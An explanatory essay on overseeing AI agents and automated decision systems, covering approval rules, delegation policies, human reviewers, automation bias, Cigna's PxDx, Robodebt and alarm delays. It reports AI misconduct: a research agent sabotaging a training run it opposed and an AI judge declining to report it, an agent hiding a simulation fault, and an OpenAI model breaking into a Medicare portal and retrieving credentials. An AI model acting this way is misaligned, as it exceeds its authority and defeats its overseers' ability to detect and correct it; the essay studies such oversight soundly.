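Asking a person to approve everything an agent does would defeat the purpose of using an agent. DeBardeleben (2026) says in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that limits on an agent should depend on the possible harm, the uncertainty around the action, how easily someone can reverse it and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. Ordinary expected-loss reasoning can combine these four factors into a rule.

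Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong. If it is wrong, someone notices and undoes it in time with probability *r*, at a cost of *U*. Otherwise the organisation and its customers lose *L*. A reviewer catches a share *d* of wrong actions, and each review costs *c*, including the delay. Approval is worth requiring when

*d* × *p* × [*r* × *U* + (1 − *r*) × *L*] > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. In the example below, a review costs £5, the reviewer catches 80% of wrong actions, and undoing a wrong action costs £20.

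| | Put a claim on hold | Delete a claim file for good | Delete a file, but keep a copy for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance someone undoes it in time | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| Loss if nobody does | £400 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected loss per action | £0.78 | £90 | £5.10 |
| Loss that approval prevents | £0.62 | £72 | £4.08 |
| Worth a £5 review? | No | Yes | No |

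The agent is four times as likely to be wrong when it puts a claim on hold as when it deletes a file, but only the deletion, which is permanent, needs approval. The review is worth its cost unless the agent makes fewer than one wrong deletion in about 2,900. Keeping a copy of each deleted file for a month reduces the expected loss by about £85 per deletion, compared with £72 for the reviewer, and is probably cheaper.

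The reviewer's catch rate matters as well. If she approves almost everything and catches only 5% of wrong deletions, her review costs £5 and prevents £4.50 of loss. Deletion is still almost as dangerous as it was without review, so the insurer should make it reversible or withdraw the agent's permission to delete.

The rule treats actions one at a time, but an agent that misreads a retention policy may delete a thousand files because of that one mistake. The rule also counts a small chance of ruin as a modest average loss, so an organisation may want to ban outright any action that could ruin it. The loss *L* has to include harm to customers, or an insurer could conclude that wrongful refusals cost it almost nothing.

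### Authority that changes with the evidence

The insurer won't know *p* exactly, and *p* may rise when the pipes freeze. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes a policy for changing an AI system's authority as evidence comes in. The policy uses three outputs from the AI system: its probabilities for what conditions currently hold, its recommendation, and a figure for its own confidence. The organisation also needs a second recommendation from a method that it has already validated. It then carries out a blend of the two:

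action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × validated recommendation

Here α is the AI system's share of authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI system recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares and the validated method recommends 40%, then with an α of 0.25, 50% of the fund goes into shares.

Before setting α, the policy updates a belief about current conditions. Suppose that yesterday the insurer thought there was a 10% chance that a freeze had set in. If an ordinary day turns into a freeze 10% of the time, and a freeze lasts into the next day 80% of the time, the chance of a freeze today is 17%. The AI system then reads the morning's claims and puts the chance at 70%. Bayes' rule multiplies 17% by 70% for a freeze and 83% by 30% for no freeze, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives a 32% chance of a freeze.

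The next step is to calculate Belief-at-Risk, which is *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*. *H* measures how uncertain the belief is, from 0 for certainty to 1 when all conditions look equally likely. *D* measures how far the belief has moved since the last round, and *C* is the expected loss under that belief. If a freeze causes ten times the loss of an ordinary day, Belief-at-Risk becomes almost five times as high when the estimated probability of a freeze rises from a steady 10% to 32%.

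The policy sets α by weighing the expected gain, now and in later rounds, against several penalties. One penalty is α multiplied by Belief-at-Risk and by a weight that the organisation chooses according to how cautious it wants to be. Authority therefore narrows when beliefs become uncertain, unstable or alarming, and widens when the evidence improves, but a higher confidence figure from the AI system does not change it by itself.

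The paper tested this on simulated markets and on a replay of historical market data. In the replay, improving the AI system's evidence raised its share of authority from 0.26 to 0.76, while changing only its reported confidence had no effect. In 500 simulated runs of an AI system that starts to fail, following that system alone lost 2.5% a year, while the policy gained 5.6% and the validated method alone gained 5.3%. Most of the policy's benefit therefore came from having a safe method to fall back on. When the AI system was excellent, the policy's caution reduced returns to 6.1% a year, compared with 8.9% for following the system alone.

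The policy also outscored five simpler rules in three of four settings. A rule that retreats towards the validated method did better when the AI system was consistently poor. The score favoured the policy because it penalised risky delegation in much the same way as the policy's own objective does. On return relative to risk, the policy's average rank only tied with that of a rule based on the AI system's confidence. In the historical replay, this measure fell from 1.54 to −0.08 as the evidence improved and the AI system gained authority. The paper says its aim was not to find a profitable strategy, but the result is still awkward for a policy meant to extend authority when the AI system has earned it.

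None of these tests involved an agent with an account. Blending works for quantities, so the insurer could raise its agent's payment limit from £200 to £500 as the agent's record improves. But it can't blend deleting a file with keeping it, so it would have to either grant or withhold permission to delete files.

Belief-at-Risk also has a gap, because it falls to zero when a belief is certain (*H* = 0), even if the insurer is certain of the worst condition. Only the policy's other penalties would then restrain the AI system. The belief also comes partly from the AI system's own probabilities, so an overconfident system can make delegation look safer. The policy tracks past reliability, which should correct this over time, but the correction may come too late if an action is irreversible.

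### Accountability before the action

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues for settling permissions in advance because of a mismatch he calls accountability asymmetry. A human operator knows before she acts that she could lose her job for misusing her authority. An AI agent has no job to lose, and although its operators can retrain it or shut it down, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, after the harm.

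DeBardeleben's example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen a numerical tolerance or drop the diagnostic that shows the problem, and the job would finish with the problem hidden. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows she may be held responsible for it later. For an agent, he argues, the organisation has to build accountability into the deployment before the agent acts. That means narrow permissions, trial runs in a disposable copy, separate approval for sensitive changes, a log that nobody can alter, and an external way to stop the agent. If it is unclear whether the agent is authorised, the system should refuse to act.

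The approver also has to be independent of the agent. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. Two-person approval gives little protection if the second approver is a model with the same disposition as the agent.

One objection is that the law already holds companies responsible for autopilots and medical devices, and could do the same for AI agents. DeBardeleben agrees that liability gives a company a reason to install controls, but argues that a lawsuit comes too late to stop a deletion. He also sees some merit in the objection that he is only renaming ordinary operations safety.

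The Amazon outage complicates DeBardeleben's argument. An engineer who could have lost his job was present in December, but according to the Financial Times this did not help, because he had let the agent take the step at which he might have hesitated. DeBardeleben says that the pressure on people is often weak, and he does not measure how much protection it gives. His advice still holds, because a narrower role would have stopped a careless engineer as well as a careless agent. At the insurer, somebody would have to own the agent's account, write down what it may do, and remove the engineer's old right to delete files before the agent first logs in.

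## The person assigned to check the system

The insurer can hire someone to check its claims agent. This reviewer may open and change any proposal before it takes effect, so she formally controls every decision. About 1,000 claims reach her each week. She needs about 45 minutes to read the policy, surveyor's report and photographs for each claim, so she has time to read 50. She approves the other 950 based on a single line on her screen.

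### Who decides the claims she doesn't read

Aghion and Tirole have a simple model of this situation. A superior has formal authority, and a subordinate advises her. She learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and he learns enough to make a recommendation with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the option she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts it because she might do worse by choosing blind. His favourite is also hers with probability *a*, which measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version, an option that suits only him is worth nothing to her, and if neither of them knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected gain is

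*B* × [*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *a*]

minus the cost of the effort she puts into informing herself.

At the insurer, *E* is 5%. Suppose that the adviser is informed about 90% of claims and that its aims match the reviewer's 80% of the time. A week's claims then divide as follows.

| What happens | Claims per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The reviewer reads the file and decides | 50 |
| The adviser decides, and she would have agreed | 684 |
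| The adviser decides, and she would have chosen differently | 171 |
| Neither knows enough to decide | 95 |

The reviewer has formal authority over all 1,000 claims but real authority over only 50, while the adviser has real authority over 855. The insurer gets about 73% of the value it would get if the reviewer read everything.

Doubling her reading to 100 claims a week raises that figure to about 75%. Raising the agreement between the adviser's aims and hers from 80% to 90% raises it to 82%. If agreement stayed at 80%, she would have to read about 355 claims a week to reach 82%. When a reviewer can read so few claims, the insurer gains more by bringing the adviser's aims closer to hers than by giving her another day to read.

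Her share also shrinks if the business grows. With ten times as many claims and the same reviewer, *E* falls to 0.5%, though her job description stays the same. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* says that producing another AI output takes very little effort, while checking one properly still takes someone's attention. It suggests asking which means of review and correction would grow if use of the system grew a hundredfold.

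Aghion and Tirole's superior also reads less as her adviser gets better. On average, she gains (1 − *ea*) × *B* by opening one more file, which is 28% of *B* in the example. If her adviser gives her what she wants 98% of the time, the gain falls to 2% of *B*. She may reasonably stop looking, and the remaining errors then go uncaught. In the theory, she also checks less thoroughly when delay does more harm. An insurer that promises a decision within five days should therefore expect a less thorough check than one that allows a month.

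### When the adviser is a model

Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, and some of their reasoning changes when the adviser is software. Their uninformed subordinate admits that he doesn't know, since a random choice could turn out very badly for him. But a claims model may return an answer for every claim, including claims for frozen pipes, which weren't in its training data. Unless somebody has built in a way for it to abstain, it will also issue decisions on the 95 claims that nobody understands, and the reviewer can't tell those decisions from the rest.

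In the original theory, Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to keep its managers somewhat overloaded, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled less often has more reason to investigate. A claims model doesn't work harder when it is checked less, so overloading the reviewer only hurts the insurer. More checking may even improve the model if the developer hears about the faults the reviewer finds.

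The subordinate had interests such as an easier job or a promotion. A claims model has no such interests, so *a* depends mostly on what its developer trained it to pursue. The developer's staff, including the engineer who set the passing score, therefore hold real authority over many of the 855 claims. However, an AI agent can also pursue a goal that nobody intended.

A model's mistakes also tend to repeat. Human assessors have different bad habits, but a single model can misread the same clause in every claim that contains it. A small random sample can therefore help a reviewer find a fault, even though she corrects very few claims along the way. If a fault affects 20 of the week's 1,000 claims, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one affected claim, and that may be enough for her to work out what is wrong.

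### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a review process at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims.

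The new process, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), removed most of that cost. Cigna listed tests and treatments along with the diagnoses that justified each one. Software compared each claim with the list and sent mismatches to the company's medical directors, doctors who signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

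Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken her about five working years. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

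Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. By its account, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and its refusals are less than 1% of all the company's claims. It said the check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and most patients who used a doctor in Cigna's network owe nothing extra. A doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, or appeal. Cigna also said that its medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to refuse them, and that the savings go to its clients. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* summarises the company's position that a physician reviews the claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

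Most of Cigna's reply is compatible with the original report. If 94% of claims passed in those two months, the 300,000 refusals would be the other 6% of about five million. But the 94% measures how often the codes matched, and the dispute is about what the doctors did when the codes didn't match. Cigna claims individual review, but Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims. Cigna's reply doesn't include a count of how often medical directors overruled the software, which would help settle the matter.

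Cigna (2023) also said in a press statement that PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, and Cigna (2025) repeated in court that it is not an "algorithm". Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the company is right that nothing here learned from data, which makes the case more useful for studying authority. The software may have matched every code correctly. On the reporters' account, the people who wrote the list held the real authority. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million. It added the test, and that decision determined the outcome of far more claims than any later signature did.

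Patients sued Cigna in California. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that a doctor using PxDx met that condition. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed. The judge wrote that the plan's plain language didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

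A judge at that stage generally takes the patients' allegations as true, so this was not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also found, on the evidence before him, that PxDx had not been used to review the claims of three of the six patients, including the woman the case is named after. According to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still taking evidence in August 2026, and patients in Connecticut had brought a second class action over PxDx.

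### Why people defer to software

A reviewer with more than a second per case may still accept what the software proposes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define the term as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. In an error of commission, she follows a wrong instruction despite having better evidence in front of her.

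Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the effect in 1999 by giving students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it.

A natural remedy is to make people answer for their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same three researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Students who expected to answer for other things, such as their response speed, did not improve in the same way. Cigna's scorecard, as ProPublica describes it, counted cases cleared, which is closer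 to measuring speed than accuracy.

In their earlier study, Mosier and colleagues had tried this remedy on professional pilots, but telling them that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Wilkins writes in a university thesis that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automated systems.

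Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

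The trial was small, and the comparison group had correct advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from correct advice helping that group, rather than from bad advice harming the first group. The trial is still evidence against the idea that a short course enables a reviewer to recognize a fluent wrong answer.

Showing the reviewer the system's reasons does not always help either. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of earlier research, reports that detailed explanations can overload people and push them towards accepting the output. At the insurer, a paragraph of reasons under each of 1,000 proposals would give the reviewer more to read in the same amount of time.

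### When overriding makes things worse

The discussion so far might suggest that reviewers should override more often, and Hoffman, Kahn and Li tested a similar idea in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). They used data from 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs such as call-centre work. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire whom they liked, such as a yellow applicant who had impressed them in the interview over a green one.

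New hires stayed about 15% longer after the firms began testing. But the more often managers overrode the test, the sooner their hires left, even among managers choosing from similar pools of applicants. If the managers had mostly been acting on something the test didn't measure, their exceptions should have turned out better. The researchers conclude that many of these managers were biased or mistaken.

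The main measure was how long people stayed, but a manager may care about other things. The firms also didn't assign discretion at random, and some individual exceptions were probably good. Still, simple arithmetic shows how such a result could arise. Suppose the insurer's model gets 950 of 1,000 claims right, and a reviewer with time to check them all overturns 60% of its mistakes and 5% of its correct proposals. She fixes 30 claims and spoils about 48, so the insurer makes about 18 more wrong decisions than it would without her.

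If the model is right 95% of the time, right proposals are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the reviewer must be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong proposal as a right one to break even. If the model is right only 80% of the time, four times as likely is enough. The reviewer therefore has to be more discerning when the model is more accurate, and the insurer can't assume that she will improve as the model does.

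Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the system, and worse than the system alone when the system was better.

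These sums count every mistake equally, which is wrong in many settings. A wrongly refused customer may spend the winter without a kitchen, whereas a wrongful payment costs the insurer some money. The insurer could therefore let the reviewer turn refusals into payments but not the reverse. Her bad overrides would then cost the company money but leave no customer unpaid. Cigna's process had the same asymmetry, since the company paid matching claims automatically and its doctors saw only candidates for refusal. Their overrides could only turn refusals into payments, but that protects patients only if the doctors look at the claims.

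### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person in the reviewer's position can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the automated system. This protects the reputation of the system and of the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over with conflicting instrument readings. They made serious mistakes. Elish argues that the public account focused on those mistakes and gave too little weight to the automation, which had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment. Writers have since applied her phrase to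 the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Recent experiments suggest that onlookers shift responsibility in this direction. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the description gave no reason to blame one member more than the other. Participants rated the person's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

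| Study | Whom the participant judged | Paired with an AI system | Paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 |

People assigned 7 to 14 points more to a person who worked with an AI system, even when they imagined being that person. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that the AI system has less autonomy, so the human must have had the choice. This belief would be mistaken at a bank where the loan officer approves hundreds of proposals a day.

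The participants were judging an imagined case, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. Other experiments have found that people are quick to blame an algorithm when it acts alone. The new studies apply to shared work where nobody can tell whether the person or the algorithm caused the mistake, which is often true of a reviewer's work.

Aghion and Tirole mention a fairer rule, which they attribute to a growing school of legal thought. Liability should take account of real authority, so a superior who oversees a few activities should bear more of it than one who oversees many. By that rule, the insurer's reviewer would be liable for the 50 claims she read, and whoever decided that one person could check 1,000 would be liable for much of the rest.

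In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues more broadly against relying on reviewers. He examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight and compared what they require with research on what people can do. He concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight.

Green argues that a policy of having an official oversee an algorithm can do more harm than having no such policy. An agency that would struggle to defend a faulty algorithm can point to the official who has the last word, so the policy makes the algorithm look legitimate without correcting it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can both blame the official. Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works,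 before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm's use.

Green's proposal allows human review, but the agency would have to test its claim that "a person checks every refusal." The proposal's weakness is that testing takes time and money, and an agency without enough of either might keep an older manual process that is worse. His argument also applies to the European Union's AI Act, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to give reviewers competence, training and authority, because a reviewer can have all three and still have 1,000 claims to check each week.

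### What reviewers need to catch errors

Defenders of human review reply that the failures come from bad working conditions, and that trained people with time and power do catch errors. Their best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

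Nobody had told the staff about the fault. They were able to work around it because they had heard or read the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that didn't come from the score. The Cigna doctors ProPublica described had no such evidence because they never opened the file.

Having the file may not be enough, though. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and the patient, himself a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was how a doctor would find one. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had looked at the records but applied only the company's criteria. The outside reviewer, who didn't work for Cigna, judged whether the patient had needed the test.

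The evidence therefore supports assigning a reviewer who has information that the system lacks, enough time to use it, and freedom to depart from the system's criteria. She should be accountable for accuracy rather than speed. She has to be better than the system on the cases she changes, which the managers in the hiring study were not. None of these studies varied all the conditions together, so nobody knows how much each one contributes or whether most of them would be enough.

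An insurer can check how well its reviewer is doing. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates, as a rough measure of who has real authority. If the insurer's reviewer overrules the agent only twice in 1,000 claims, either the agent rarely makes mistakes or she isn't checking its decisions carefully. To find out which, the insurer could add 20 refusals it knows to be wrong to her queue, with no letters attached, and count how many she catches. It could also ask an independent assessor to redo a sample of the claims she changed.

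Suppose she does well on both tests, and in one week in December she overturns eleven refusals of burst-pipe claims. She has read only one claim in twenty, so there are probably about 200 more like them. She can override only one claim at a time, and she has no authority to change or suspend the model.

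## Raising an alarm and stopping a system

The reviewer who overturned eleven refusals in a week can pay those eleven customers. About 30 others still get a wrongful refusal every day, and to prevent that she has to find somebody with stop authority and persuade him to use it. The time between the start of a fault and its end has three parts: the time until somebody detects it, the time until the warning reaches a person who can suspend the system, and the time until that person acts. If the fault does harm at a steady rate, then

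harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to reach + time to act)

Say the reviewer needs 7 days to see the pattern. Her manager wants a written summary, so the warning takes another 5 days to reach the risk officer, who spends 10 days getting the developer to switch off automatic refusals. Over those 22 days the system refuses about 660 customers, 210 of them before anyone at the insurer knows about the problem and 450 afterwards. The 210 depends mostly on monitoring, and the 450 mostly on who has the authority to stop the system and how hard it is to reach them.

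A monitor that raised the alarm after one day would spare 180 customers. But if the developer insists on thirty days' notice, the delay grows to 42 days and affects 1,260 customers, and the monitor still spares only 180 of them. An insurer could easily spend money on shortening a short delay and ignore a long one, because monitoring software is easier to buy than a better contract.

The formula fails when harm doesn't arrive at a steady rate. An agent that deletes the only copy of a claims archive does nearly all its damage in a second, so stopping it an hour later prevents almost none of it. A fault that spreads does more harm each day. If it hits 10 claims on the first day and the daily number doubles, it has hit 1,270 after a week and 2,550 a day later, so the eighth day does about as much harm as the first seven together. Delay can also make harm permanent. The insurer can still pay a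 customer it refused last week, but by spring she may have borrowed money for the repairs or moved out.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) gives OpenAI's account of a June 2026 test of an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

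Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Interval | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal on 19 June; OpenAI's security team has recorded it by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, and Services Australia, which runs the portal |
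| OpenAI emails Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Services Australia's staff see the email on 11 September | About a day and a half | Services Australia |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber-security officials learn of it, nine days after the email | About seven and a half days | The Australian government |

The total is 92 days, including 83 days of delay that OpenAI could have shortened. News reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, usually give 84 days instead of 83 because they count from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

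Like OpenAI, Services Australia missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but if it is true, OpenAI has dealt with its part of the first interval.

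OpenAI's security team already knew about the break-in during the next 29 days, so better monitoring would not have shortened them. The company says it had meant to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and the break-in didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a Guardian report. It isn't publicly known whether Altman had heard about it by then. In October the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same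 inquiry that his company would have given notice within days.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that it described "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". A busy analyst could have read this as a tip about a weakness in the portal, when OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already used the weakness to get in. The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email.

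The 92-day delay left Services Australia exposed to a weakness it didn't know about, with credentials in outside hands that it had no reason to change. But nobody has shown that an earlier email would have reduced the damage, because the agent got in on a single morning and no public account says that it came back or that anyone else used the same weakness.

OpenAI may have lost more from the delay than Australia did. If someone had raised an alarm in June, the company would have known weeks before the Hugging Face break-in that its agents were willing to break into other people's systems. Nobody knows whether it would have acted on the warning.

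### Robodebt

Services Australia had itself been responsible for a much more harmful failure to stop an automated system. Under its earlier name, the Department of Human Services, it used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayment from people who had supposedly understated their earnings and so received too much welfare. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

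Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had a figure for the whole year. Robodebt divided that figure by 26. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Robodebt would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income. She could then get a bill unless she produced evidence such as old payslips.

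The fault in Robodebt lay with the rule and with the people who could have withdrawn it but didn't. The system didn't use a machine-learning model, and its computer divided by 26 correctly. A more accurate computer would have produced the same unlawful bills.

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials in both departments knew about the problem. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, received a briefing that said the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said it would not. The Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask why the advice had changed, a finding he rejects.

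In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for welfare appeals, ruled that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services received the ruling, did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, so most of those people had no way of learning of the ruling. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised the Department of Social Services in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had reached the same conclusion and while it faced a court challenge.

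Ministers could have ended the scheme sooner, and so could the head of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, by telling her staff to stop averaging. The Commission found that she did nothing of substance when she came across information that pointed to the scheme's illegality. By its account, ministers were looking for savings and officials went to great lengths to oblige them. Some officials misled the Ombudsman's office, which examined the scheme in 2017. Stopping the scheme would have meant giving up savings already in the government's budget, so those with the authority to stop it had a reason not to look into its legality.

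The lawyers had found the fault before the first letter went out, so faster detection would have made no difference here. Almost all of the delay, nearly five years, came after their warning. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. If the claims were spread evenly over time, each extra year added roughly 100,000 people. The government has repaid the money it collected, but the Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

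### How a warning becomes normal

Robodebt's officials had written legal advice. Sometimes everyone can see the evidence of a fault but people gradually stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

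Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. Gas damaged a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring could have survived worse, and classed the risk as acceptable. When damage appeared again, they had a precedent, and each safe return made it easier to accept the risk again. When later flights caused worse damage, engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted rather than against the original design. Vaughan argues that the people involved mostly followed the rules and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly.

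On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built its boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and the company's own managers withdrew the advice. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision, and could have stopped the launch, had never heard of the original objection.

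At the insurer, normalisation could begin with the refusal rate. The trial predicted that the model would refuse 4% of claims. In October it refuses 6%, somebody checks a few files and finds nothing seriously wrong, and the 6% goes into the monthly report. November's 7% then looks like only a small increase. A fixed threshold based on the trial would catch this, provided nobody can raise it without the approval of whoever accepted the trial.

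Vaughan's idea is easier to apply after a disaster than to test before one. Organisations tolerate thousands of small departures from plan, most of which never hurt anybody, and people write books only about the fatal ones. The idea also explains only part of Robodebt. The department had used averaging in some cases before the scheme began, so the practice was familiar, but officials who hid legal advice had not simply grown used to a risk.

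### People who could stop the work and don't

Many oil, chemical and construction companies give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. Chevron had such a policy at its refinery in Richmond, California, when workers found a leaking pipe in August 2012. Staff tried to deal with the leak for more than two hours without shutting the unit down. The pipe then ruptured, and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees before it caught fire. All 19 escaped, but about 15,000 people in the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

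In its 2013 interim report, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, said that people might not use this right because they think someone more senior should decide, are reluctant to hold up the work, or fear punishment. Chevron's own surveys had shown that employees' willingness to stop work fell between 2008 and 2010, so the company had some evidence that the right was weakening while the policy stayed the same.

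Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, gave its workers the right to stop a job. But in a survey shortly before the rig exploded in April 2010, 46% of the workers surveyed said some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the national commission on the disaster. The title of Weber, MacGregor and colleagues' (2018) study of stop-work decisions describes a more ordinary difficulty: *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"*.

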